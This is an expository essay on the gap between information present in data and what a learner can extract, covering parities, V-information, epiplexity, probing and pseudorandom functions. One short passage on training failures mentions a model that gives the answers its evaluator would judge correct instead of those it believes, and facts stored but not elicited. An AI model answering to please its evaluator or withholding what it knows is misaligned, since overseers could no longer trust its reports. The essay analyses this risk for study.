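# Information Present in Data and Information a Learner Can Extract

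## What it means for data to contain information

Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another, assuming unlimited computing power. Computational learning theory, which studies what programs can learn from examples, accounts for limits on that power. The two can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. For example, an encrypted letter usually still determines every word of the original, but a reader without the key cannot recover any of them. Cryptographers deliberately widen this gap, while people who train AI systems mostly encounter it by accident, when a model fails to learn something that its training data determine, or learns it but never includes it in its output.

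The distinction goes back at least to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. In a classified report on secrecy systems, Shannon (1945) separated "theoretical secrecy" from "practical secrecy". Theoretical secrecy concerned whether someone with unlimited time could solve a cipher, and how much intercepted material it would take to leave only one solution. Practical secrecy concerned how to make a cipher hard to solve even though a solution exists. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which presented the theory publicly, assumes the enemy has the equipment to intercept and record the signal, so a message's secrecy cannot depend on the enemy lacking a recording of it.

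### A hidden rule over 100 switches

Suppose someone has secretly wired some of 100 switches to a lamp, so that the lamp lights when an odd number of the wired switches are on. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a parity. We set each switch by a fair coin toss, then record all 100 positions and whether the lamp came on. This record is one labelled example, with the positions as the input, x, and the state of the lamp as the label, y. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes the learning task in the same terms, as finding the switches that matter from random settings of all of them.

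A smaller version shows how the rule behaves. Suppose there are five switches and the wired ones are 1, 3 and 4. The setting 10110 has three wired switches on, so the lamp lights. Flip switch 4 and it goes out. Flip switch 2 and nothing happens. In symbols, let zᵢ be 1 if switch i is a wired one and 0 if it is not. Then

y = (z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ + … + z₁₀₀x₁₀₀) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means keeping only the remainder after division by 2. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines the class of parities this way, as linear functions in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. A whole rule therefore amounts to 100 bits, the string z, and anyone who has the string can work out the label of any input at once.

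### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

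I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose 30 of the 100 switches are wired. The lamp lights half the time, so H(Y) = 1. The full setting of the switches determines the lamp, so H(Y|X) = 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. If one wired switch is covered, the other 99 give no information about the lamp, even though 29 of them are wired. The covered switch is equally likely to be on or off, and its position decides whether the count is odd or even. The lamp is therefore still equally likely to be on or off whatever the other switches show, and its mutual information with them is 0 bits. The one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key bit to each bit of a message, is secure for the same reason. Each message bit is the parity of a ciphertext bit and a key bit, and an interceptor sees only the ciphertext bit.

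A partly correct guess at the parity rule doesn't help a learner find the rest of it either. According to *Pareto Frontiers*, correlations between the label and smaller sets of switches give no information about the hidden set. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that wrong guesses are indistinguishable from one another. A guess that names 29 of the 30 wired switches predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, the same as a guess that names none of them. This makes parity difficult for gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, because it works by following small improvements.

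All these figures assume that the wiring is known. Someone who does not know it and thinks every wiring equally likely starts with 100 bits of uncertainty about the string z. Each example can remove at most 1 bit of that uncertainty, because a label is only one bit.

The data processing inequality limits what any later computation can add. If Z comes from Y alone, by calculation or with some extra randomness thrown in, then for any quantity X

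I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The output of any program that reads a notebook of examples cannot contain more information about the wiring than the notebook does. If the processing is reversible, the output contains exactly as much information about the wiring as the notebook, however badly the program scrambles the examples.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality, taken at face value, appears to make synthetic training data worthless. They add that Shannon's theory seems to imply that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself without studying human games, learned little or nothing, although the trained model plays at a superhuman level. They trace these conclusions to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computation, which seems right. Unlike any real learner, such an observer could deduce perfect play in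 these games from the rules, so the training would add nothing.

### Why 110 examples settle the rule

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If S is the true set of wired switches and T is any wrong set, at least one switch belongs to only one of them. S and T predict the same label exactly when an even number of such switches are on, which happens half the time with random settings. Each random example therefore rules out a given wrong set with probability one half, and a wrong set is consistent with all of m independent examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

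The chance that at least one wrong candidate survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. For 110 examples that sum is

(2¹⁰⁰ − 1) × 2⁻¹¹⁰ < 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

With probability above 99.9%, exactly one wiring fits the notebook. Fewer than 100 examples could never guarantee this, since each example at best halves the list of candidates, so 110 is close to the minimum. Someone who already knew that only three switches mattered would need far fewer examples. They would face only 161,700 candidates, and 28 examples would bring the same sum below one in a thousand. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* shows more generally that when the learner knows that only k of the n switches matter, the number of examples required grows in proportion to k log n.

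The argument doesn't give a way to find the surviving candidate. Checking every candidate at a billion per second would take about forty trillion years. The proof would be valid even if this were the only method available.

Each example is a linear equation in the 100 unknowns of z. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* explains that if a new input is the sum (mod 2) of inputs already seen, its label must be the sum of their labels. Once the learner has 100 inputs whose sums can produce every other input, it can label any input. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate the unknowns one by one, also recovers z itself. For 110 equations it takes roughly a million elementary steps, which a laptop completes in well under a second.

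Elimination needs memory as well as time. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) notes that the number of memory bits it needs grows as n², so 100 switches require thousands of bits. The paper's main theorem proves, up to constants, a conjecture that a learner with much less memory, about the length of a single example, cannot learn parities from any polynomial number of examples. Elimination also fails when the labels contain random errors, and *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists learning parities with such errors among the most long-standing challenges in learning theory.

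### What counts as learning

A learner is an algorithm that takes labelled examples and returns a hypothesis, a rule for labelling new inputs. The learner's designer usually fixes a class of candidate rules beforehand, here the 2¹⁰⁰ parities. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same source as the examples.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard test of success. A class of rules is PAC learnable if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, a learner can use some finite number of examples to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. The same number of examples must be enough for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs.

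Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that meets this test. For a finite class H, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives a simple bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis from the class that fits all N examples has error at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / N. For the 100-switch parities, with an error of 10% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the bound gives about 760 examples. This is more than 110 because the bound must also cover distributions under which a wrong candidate errs on only a tenth of examples, whereas with coin-tossed switches it errs on half of them on average.

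VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a class is, even if the class is infinite. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible pattern of labels. For the switches it is 100, because some wiring produces each possible pattern on the hundred settings with a single switch on, and any set of 101 inputs has more possible patterns than there are wirings. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that some learner meets the PAC test for a class if and only if the class's VC dimension is finite.

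An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n³. Complexity theorists treat polynomial-time computations as feasible and exponential-time ones as infeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts Euclid's method for finding common divisors, whose steps grow in proportion to the number of digits, with factoring by trial division, whose steps grow exponentially. This division is rough, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is impractical. Still, the difference can be very large. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

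Definitions of "learnable" differ on whether they include this last requirement. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), the paper that founded the field, required learning in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues removed that requirement to study what can be learned from examples alone, then added it back as a separate one. One of their results concerns rules over n bits, where the learner must answer with a rule from the class. Polynomial-time learning is then possible exactly when the logarithm of the number of candidate rules grows polynomially with n and a polynomial-time algorithm can find a candidate that fits the examples. The first condition limits how much data the learner needs, and the second limits how long it must search. Parities meet both conditions, since the logarithm of the number of parities is n and Gaussian elimination finds one that fits the examples. Valiant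 had already recognized that the search should fail for some other functions. If good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute with a key cannot be learned in feasible time without it.

### Four conditions

Between raw data and a useful answer from a trained model stand four conditions, and each has its own way of failing.

| Condition | What it requires | Everyday failure | What would help |
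|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The data carry information about the target: an observer with unlimited computation could use them to predict it better | A coin toss that nobody recorded | Another source of data |
| Identifiable | With enough data, only one candidate rule still fits | A log of winter days on which a shop closed at five, which was also dusk: "closes at five" and "closes at dusk" both fit | One summer evening |
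| Efficiently learnable | An algorithm finds a good rule with computation that grows only polynomially in the size of the problem | An encrypted file without its key | The key, or a faster method of attack |
| Elicitable | Some feasible procedure gets a trained model to report what it has learned | A witness who knows, and whom nobody asks the right question | A better question |

The unrecorded toss also fails the other conditions, because with no information there is nothing to identify or learn. Each of the other cases isolates a single failure.

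The shop's log contains enough information to predict the next winter closing perfectly, but it doesn't determine the rule, and a thousand more winter days would not change that. The same can happen with the switches. If somebody ties switches 7 and 8 together so that they always move as one, a wiring that uses switch 7 and an otherwise identical wiring that uses switch 8 will agree on every example anyone could collect. A PAC learner still meets its criterion, since it needs only low error on inputs from the same source. But if somebody later cuts the tie, the two wirings can disagree, and the learner may have learned the wrong one. Identifiability therefore matters most for rules that have to work outside the conditions that produced the data.

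Whether an encrypted file's contents can be identified depends on whether there is enough ciphertext to leave a unique solution, a question Shannon raised in 1945. If the file is long and the key short, normally only one key turns it into sensible text. The contents are then present and identifiable, and the only obstacle is the computation needed to find the key. Under a one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the file, every possible text of that length fits equally well. The ciphertext then has no mutual information with the contents, so no amount of computation would recover them.

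The witness has the answer already, so neither more evidence nor more thinking is missing. What fails is the questioning.

These failures occur in different places in the training of AI systems. Labels can lack the information, as when a rater who cannot check a technical answer gives it scores that carry little or no information about whether it is true. Honest answers can be unidentifiable, because a model that gives the answer it rates most probable and a model that gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct get the same scores wherever the evaluator is right. Training can also store facts in a model's weights that the obvious question does not elicit. Each of these failures may look like the same wrong answer, but more labels of the same kind would not supply the information the rater lacks or distinguish the two ways of answering.

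## Measuring information for an observer with limited computation

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Newer measures keep Shannon's unit, the bit, but some limit which predictors the observer can use and others limit how long a computation can run. Both limits bring the measured information closer to what a real learner can extract from data. Neither includes the computation needed to find a good predictor, which for some data is the whole difficulty.

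### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of allowed predictors, which they call a predictive family, such as all logistic models or all neural networks of one design. Each member f takes an input x and returns a probability f[x](y) for every label y. It also makes a prediction, f[∅], when it receives no input.

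A predictor's cost on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. That is 0 bits for a label it was certain of, 1 bit for a label it gave a probability of one half, and about 3.3 bits for one it gave a tenth. The predictive V-entropy is the lowest average cost that members of V can reach or approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)].

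V-information is the reduction in cost that the input makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family must satisfy one condition, called "optional ignorance". If a member outputs a given prediction for some input, the family must also contain a member that outputs that prediction for every input. Logistic models meet this condition because their weights can be set to zero. This guarantees that V-information is never negative, since a predictor can always ignore an unhelpful input.

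If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, V-information becomes the total variance multiplied by R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Widening V can lower the two entropies but never raise them, while the difference between them, which is the V-information, may rise or fall.

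The arrow in the notation matters because V-information, unlike mutual information, can differ with direction. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, they conjecture, infeasible to reverse. If V contains everything computable in polynomial time and h is such a function, then X has far more V-information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

### How processing adds usable information

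Suppose a lamp has two switches and lights when exactly one of them is on. Its state is then the parity, or XOR, of the switch states x₁ and x₂. Let V be the set of logistic models, which compute a score s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assign probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the lamp being lit.

No choice of weights helps. The scores are b + w₁ and b + w₂ in the two cases where the lamp is lit, and b and b + w₁ + w₂ in the two where it is dark. Both pairs have the same average, so a model that raises the average score for the lit cases raises it equally for the dark ones. The loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average can only increase it. The model therefore does best by giving every case a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Then H_V(Y) and H_V(Y|X) are both 1 bit, and the V-information is 0.

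Now add the product x₁x₂ as a third input. The score s = 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 40x₁x₂ − 10 separates the cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Lamp | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | dark | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | lit | +10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | lit | +10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | dark | −10 |

The model now gives the right answer a probability of about 0.99995. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information between the inputs and the lamp was already 1 bit, since anyone who has x₁ and x₂ can work out their product. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information but fails for V-information, because a logistic model cannot multiply the inputs itself.

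Decryption is a larger step of the same kind. Xu and colleagues point out that, for a family of language-processing functions, an encrypted text has almost no usable information about its topic, while the decrypted text has plenty. They also studied synthetic videos of moving digits. When the motion is deterministic, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't be used to find the order of the frames. Using V-information with an image-prediction network as the family, they recovered the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart.

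### V-information on real data

Nobody knows the true distribution of a real dataset, so researchers estimate V-information from samples. Xu and colleagues define the empirical version, Î_V, as the value for the members of V that do best on the N examples at hand. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N),

where R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit pure noise in a sample of that size. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee for high-dimensional data, and its estimators do poorly there.

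Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) use such estimates in *Data Checklist* to test datasets for shortcuts. In SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other. For the language model T5-base, the full pairs contain 0.969 bits of usable information about the answer. The words shared by the two sentences contain 0.289 bits on their own, although they should reveal very little about it. In a dataset of tweets with hate-speech labels, a list of offensive words accounts for 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. They also find that in datasets of human preferences between two AI responses, the difference in length often provides usable information about which response people preferred.

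Because the measure depends on the observer, an edit to a text can change the usable information for one reader and not for another. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) measured how much the text of a product listing reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product, using over six million listings from the marketplace Etsy. They fine-tuned one language model to predict the agent's decision from the listing and another to predict it without the listing, then compared their prediction losses on listings neither had trained on. After ChatGPT's release, the machine-usable information rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. A human study found little or no change in the information people could use.

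### Computational entropy in cryptography

Cryptographers have measured randomness relative to an observer with limited computation since the 1980s. Their central object is the pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. No polynomial-time test can distinguish the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the seed's length. Andrew Yao showed that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time algorithm that sees the first part of the output can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

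A pseudorandom generator's output has no more Shannon entropy than its seed, which seems too low for a string that no feasible test can distinguish from noise. Computational entropy corrects this, and Finzi and colleagues describe two versions of it. Yao's version measures how far an efficient compressor can shorten the string if an efficient decompressor has to restore it. In the version by Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby, a source has k bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source with k bits of true entropy. By either measure, an n-bit output from a good generator has nearly n bits of entropy.

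These measures, like V-entropy, describe how unpredictable the data remain, but they don't measure how much a learner absorbed to predict the rest. A series of coin tosses and a passage from a novel might have the same entropy if their lengths were chosen suitably, but only the novel would teach a reader anything.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues use a two-part code to separate the two quantities. Suppose a sender wants to transmit some data in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, then the dataset itself in a code based on those probabilities, which takes about log₂ 1/P(x) bits for a dataset x. A more detailed program makes the first part longer and the second part shorter, and the best program minimizes their total length.

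Statisticians have long used this idea to choose between models. The new element is a time limit. A program P qualifies only if, for data of n bits, it can compute the probability of any given string and also produce random samples within T(n) steps. Among the programs that qualify, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are the two parts of the shortest code:

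S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Their sum is at least the Shannon entropy. It is at most n plus a small constant, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability.

Consider a generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed to a million bits, next to two simpler sources of the same length:

| Source of one million bits | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
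|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal chance | 1 bit | a few bits | very small |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | very small |
| Pseudorandom generator, random 128-bit seed | 128 bits | nearly 1,000,000 bits | very small |

The generator's Shannon entropy is 128 bits, provided that different seeds give different outputs, because an unlimited observer could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds. For a time-limited observer, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, where n is the length of the output in bits and ε is the largest advantage that any feasible test has. If the output is a million bits long and ε is one in a billion, the time-bounded entropy is less than 2.001 bits short of a million.

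The proof shows that a good model of the generator's outputs could be used to tell them from coin tosses. Suppose a fast program P gave the outputs noticeably more probability than the uniform 2⁻ⁿ. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can have a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾ or more, and a string of coin tosses is one of them with a chance of at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator's outputs were among these strings much more often, checking the probability P gives a string would distinguish the generator from coin tosses, which is impossible if the generator is secure. The entropy is therefore almost the full million bits. A trivial program already describes the data in a million bits plus a constant, so almost nothing is left for epiplexity.

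The generator is deterministic, yet it turns a seed with about 128 bits of time-bounded entropy into a string with nearly a million. Computation can create structure as well as noise. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The three rules tested have programs of almost the same length, but the results differed. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and the loss fell slowly throughout training, so epiplexity was high.

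An observer with more computation can find less structure. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with the computing budget, as models learned more of the patterns. Past a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps one by one became the better choice, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. That model had probably learned the short rule and had enough computation to run it. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, has to store millions of numbers because no physical computer could run the short program that searches every line of play.

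### Estimating both quantities from loss curves

Nobody can search all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They describe a network by the training process that produced it, because the size of a list of its weights would greatly overstate how much it had learned. For example, a model with a billion weights trained on ten sentences contains very little information about language.

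Their quicker method uses the loss curve of an ordinary training run. The loss at each step is the model's cost, in bits, on a token (a word or a piece of one) that it has not yet trained on. If Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on token Zᵢ, and P_M is the final model, the estimate is

S ≈ Σᵢ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

which is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Suppose the loss starts at 12 bits per token, falls in a straight line to 4 bits over the first million tokens, and then stays there. The area is a triangle of ½ × 8 × 1,000,000 = 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. To estimate time-bounded entropy, they multiply the final loss by the number of tokens in the dataset. For ten million tokens that would be 40 million bits.

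Random data give a flat loss curve, so the area is zero. Very simple data give a curve that drops at once, so the area is small. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

The area is only a heuristic. It is the difference between two code lengths, one for the model together with its training data and one for the data given the model. Both are upper bounds on the lengths of the shortest possible codes, so their difference is not itself a bound. The argument also doesn't show that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

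*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rigorous alternative. The method uses two models, a teacher that trains on real data and a student that becomes the compressed model. At each step, the student generates numbered candidates for its next batch of training data, using random numbers that the sender and receiver share. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate so that the selected batch follows the teacher's distribution, then transmits only that candidate's number. The receiver has an identical copy of the student, so it can regenerate the batch and train on it, which keeps the two copies identical without giving the receiver access to the teacher.

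When the teacher's distribution is Q and the student's is P, sending the number takes roughly KL(Q‖P) bits. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from Q with a code designed for P, and it is zero when the two models agree. Its sum over all steps is the length of a code that reproduces the student, and unpredictable details of the data add nothing to it. Researchers can calculate this length without sending the numbers, by drawing batches directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The area method usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

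With either method, Finzi and colleagues look for the model size and training length that give the shortest total code within the time limit. For a network with N parameters, they count 6N operations for each training token and 2N for each token of the dataset it then encodes. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, web text had higher epiplexity than chess games or small images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random, such as the exact value of each pixel. They suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks. It can be only part of the explanation, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model can absorb, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

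### What a successful probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. Because the activations are a function of the input sentence, the data processing inequality implies that they cannot have more mutual information with a grammatical property than the sentence does, even if a probe can use them to tell nouns from verbs.

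In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues treated probing as an estimate of mutual information. They concluded that the activations of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does, provided that different sentences give different activations. In the task they report, their estimates for BERT were at most 12% higher than those for a control that represented each word without its context.

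Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate. A table that assigned every sentence its own arbitrary number would have the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's activations do, but it would be useless to a linguist. They argue that probing estimates V-information, where the family V is the type of probe used. A successful probe then shows that the model's earlier layers have put the property into a form that this type of probe can use. In the two-switch example, a linear probe extracts no information about the answer from a layer that stores only x₁ and x₂, but it extracts the full answer from a layer that also stores their product.

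This reading seems better, and it makes the choice of probe part of the result, so researchers who report that a layer "contains" a property should also report the probe they used.

Researchers usually judge a probe by subtracting the score of a baseline, such as a probe on the model's first layer, which represents words without context. This can mislead if the two layers hold different parts of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the layer of interest. The difference between their scores estimates what the layer adds. For coarse parts of speech in the language model ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between the layers was of information that the baseline already had. In a later model, RoBERTa,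 the part-of-speech information that context supplies stayed accessible much deeper in the network than earlier probes had suggested.

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the property may be absent or may be present in a form the probe cannot use. Xu and colleagues found an example in work on fairness, where developers train a representation to hide an attribute such as race or gender from an adversary network. On three standard datasets, the representations hid the attribute well from the kind of network they had been trained against, but other kinds of network recovered it.

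Training may also have failed to find a good probe even though one exists. This is a minor concern for the linear probes with a logistic output that Hewitt and colleagues use, because their loss function is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. A larger neural network used as the probe does not have this guarantee.

Some researchers also want to know how many examples a probe needs. V-information doesn't measure this, because it considers only the best member of the family. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that depends on the amount of data available, and so reflects how easy a property is to extract. Like V-information, this measure can increase when the data is processed. But limiting data is different from limiting computation. An ideal Bayesian learner has unlimited computation, so it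 would gain nearly the full bit about the 100-switch lamp from the 110 examples that determine its wiring.

### Predictors that exist and predictors that training finds

For the 100-switch lamp, let V contain a predictor for every possible wiring, along with predictors that ignore the switches. One of these predicts the lamp perfectly, so the V-information is 1 bit, whether or not anyone can pick that predictor out of the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Gaussian elimination could find it from clean labels, but the V-information would still be 1 bit if a training procedure never found it.

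Errors in the labels make the wiring harder to learn. Suppose the record of the lamp is wrong one time in ten. The best predictor uses the right wiring with 90% confidence, its average log loss is about 0.47 bits, and the V-information is 0.53 bits. With 100 switches, a learner can still find the wiring by drawing 100 examples, solving for the wiring as if they were all correct, and checking the result against the remaining examples. About one draw in 38,000 is free of errors, so this is manageable. With 1,000 switches, wired and unwired, the learner needs 1,000 clean examples in one draw, which takes around 10⁴⁶ tries. Better algorithms exist, but no known one runs in polynomial time. The V-information is 0.53 bits in both cases, even though the wiring is far harder to learn with 1,000 switches.

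Epiplexity, as defined, has the same gap. Suppose we want the shortest description of the labels in a million records from the 1,000-switch lamp, given the switch settings. A fast program can store the wiring in about 1,000 bits, plus a little for the instructions, and shorten the description of the labels by about 530,000 bits. The definition therefore gives an epiplexity of roughly 1,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 470,000 bits, whether or not any feasible procedure could have discovered the wiring. The same happens with the pseudorandom generator if someone fixes the seed in advance. A program that stores the 128-bit seed reproduces the whole million-bit string, and nearly all the time-bounded entropy disappears.

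Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits only the time a predictor takes to run, not the time needed to find it, so the best predictor may be far from anything that training produces. They present their own single limit on training and prediction together as an improvement. That describes their estimates well but their formal definition less well, because the definition's time limit covers training only if the program itself does the training. A program may instead contain the result, as in one of their proofs, where the model stores the secret key of a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

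On the noisy lamp, a network that never found the wiring would have a flat loss of 1 bit per label, and the area under its curve would suggest no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy. These estimates would be far from the values the definition gives, though they would correctly describe what this network could learn from these data. The paper lists the use of one architecture and one learning algorithm, in place of all programs, as a possible source of error. Its authors expect such errors to be minor in most cases and unlikely to reorder datasets that differ clearly. That is plausible for text and images, but data with a hidden key are an exception.

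Work on V-information mostly assumes that training finds the best predictor in V. Xu and colleagues write that in practice one can search V efficiently, for instance by gradient descent. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that large language models aren't guaranteed to reach the best predictor, but assume that the model they end up with is the best. Zhang and colleagues also say that training may miss it, but cite the error bound of Xu and colleagues as a reason to trust their estimate. That bound compares the true value with the value for the best predictors on the sample, so it limits the error from having too few examples, but not the error from training that stops at a worse predictor.

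In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues suggest closing the gap by allowing only models that a given optimisation procedure can reach with a given architecture. With this restriction, V-information for the noisy lamp would be zero for any procedure that never does better than chance. However, the measure would then describe a particular learner as much as the data, and would change with the learner's settings. The restricted family would also have to keep the predictors that ignore the input, or V-information could turn negative. The training data would need to be specified too, because well-chosen examples may lead an optimiser to a rule that it would never find from random ones.

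## When enough data still leave learning infeasible

In the example of the 1,000-switch lamp with some wrong labels, the data determine the wiring, but no known algorithm finds it in feasible time. A faster algorithm might exist that nobody has found yet. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) focuses on which functions efficient algorithms can and cannot learn. The best evidence that some functions cannot be learned efficiently comes from cryptography, where a single argument covers every possible learning method.

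### One-way and pseudorandom functions

A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute it but no efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate. A computer can multiply two 500-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

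A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_s, one for each secret key s. Anyone with the key can compute F_s(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F_s from a function whose outputs were each chosen by coin tosses, even if it can get the outputs for inputs of its choice. A truly random function from 100 bits to 100 bits takes 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ bits to write down, while the key may be only 100 bits long. Alan Turing described a small program on a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers from its past ones.

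Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, built such a family from a pseudorandom generator G that stretches k bits to 2k. Let G₀(s) be the left half of G(s) and G₁(s) the right half. Each bit of the input then selects a half. For the input 011,

F_s(011) = G₁(G₁(G₀(s))).

The outputs are the leaves of a binary tree with the key at its root. For 100-bit inputs, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, but computing any one of them takes only 100 calls to G.

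The security proof replaces the strings in the tree with coin tosses, one level at a time. The first stage is the real function and the last is a truly random one. Suppose some test distinguished the two with an advantage of 10%. With 100 levels, the test would distinguish at least one pair of neighbouring stages with an advantage of 0.1% or more. Those two stages differ only in whether certain strings came from G or from coin tosses, so the test would break the generator.

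The 1983 proof started from one-way functions that are also one-to-one. Later work removed the one-to-one condition, so pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, as Bogdanov and Rosen state in *Pseudorandom Functions*. This is surprising because a one-way function only has to hide its input, while a pseudorandom function must avoid every pattern that an efficient test could detect.

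### How a learner would break a pseudorandom function

A pseudorandom function family with 128-bit keys and one-bit outputs contains at most 2¹²⁸ functions, so the PAC bound for finite classes applies. With about 9,600 random examples, there is at least a 99.9% probability that every function in the family that fits them all is at least 99% accurate. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify a function that accurate.

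Suppose someone has an efficient learner for all small circuits, meaning networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. The following steps turn that learner into an attack.

1. For each key s, a small circuit with the key built in computes F_s. The learner must therefore succeed on F_s.
2. A tester receives a sealed box that contains either F_s, with a random key, or a truly random function. It collects labelled examples from the box and runs the learner on them.
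3. The tester picks new inputs and compares the learner's predictions with the box's outputs.
4. If the box contains F_s, most predictions are right. If it contains a random function, the new outputs are independent of everything the learner has seen, so about half the predictions are right.
5. The tester can now tell the two cases apart in polynomial time, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

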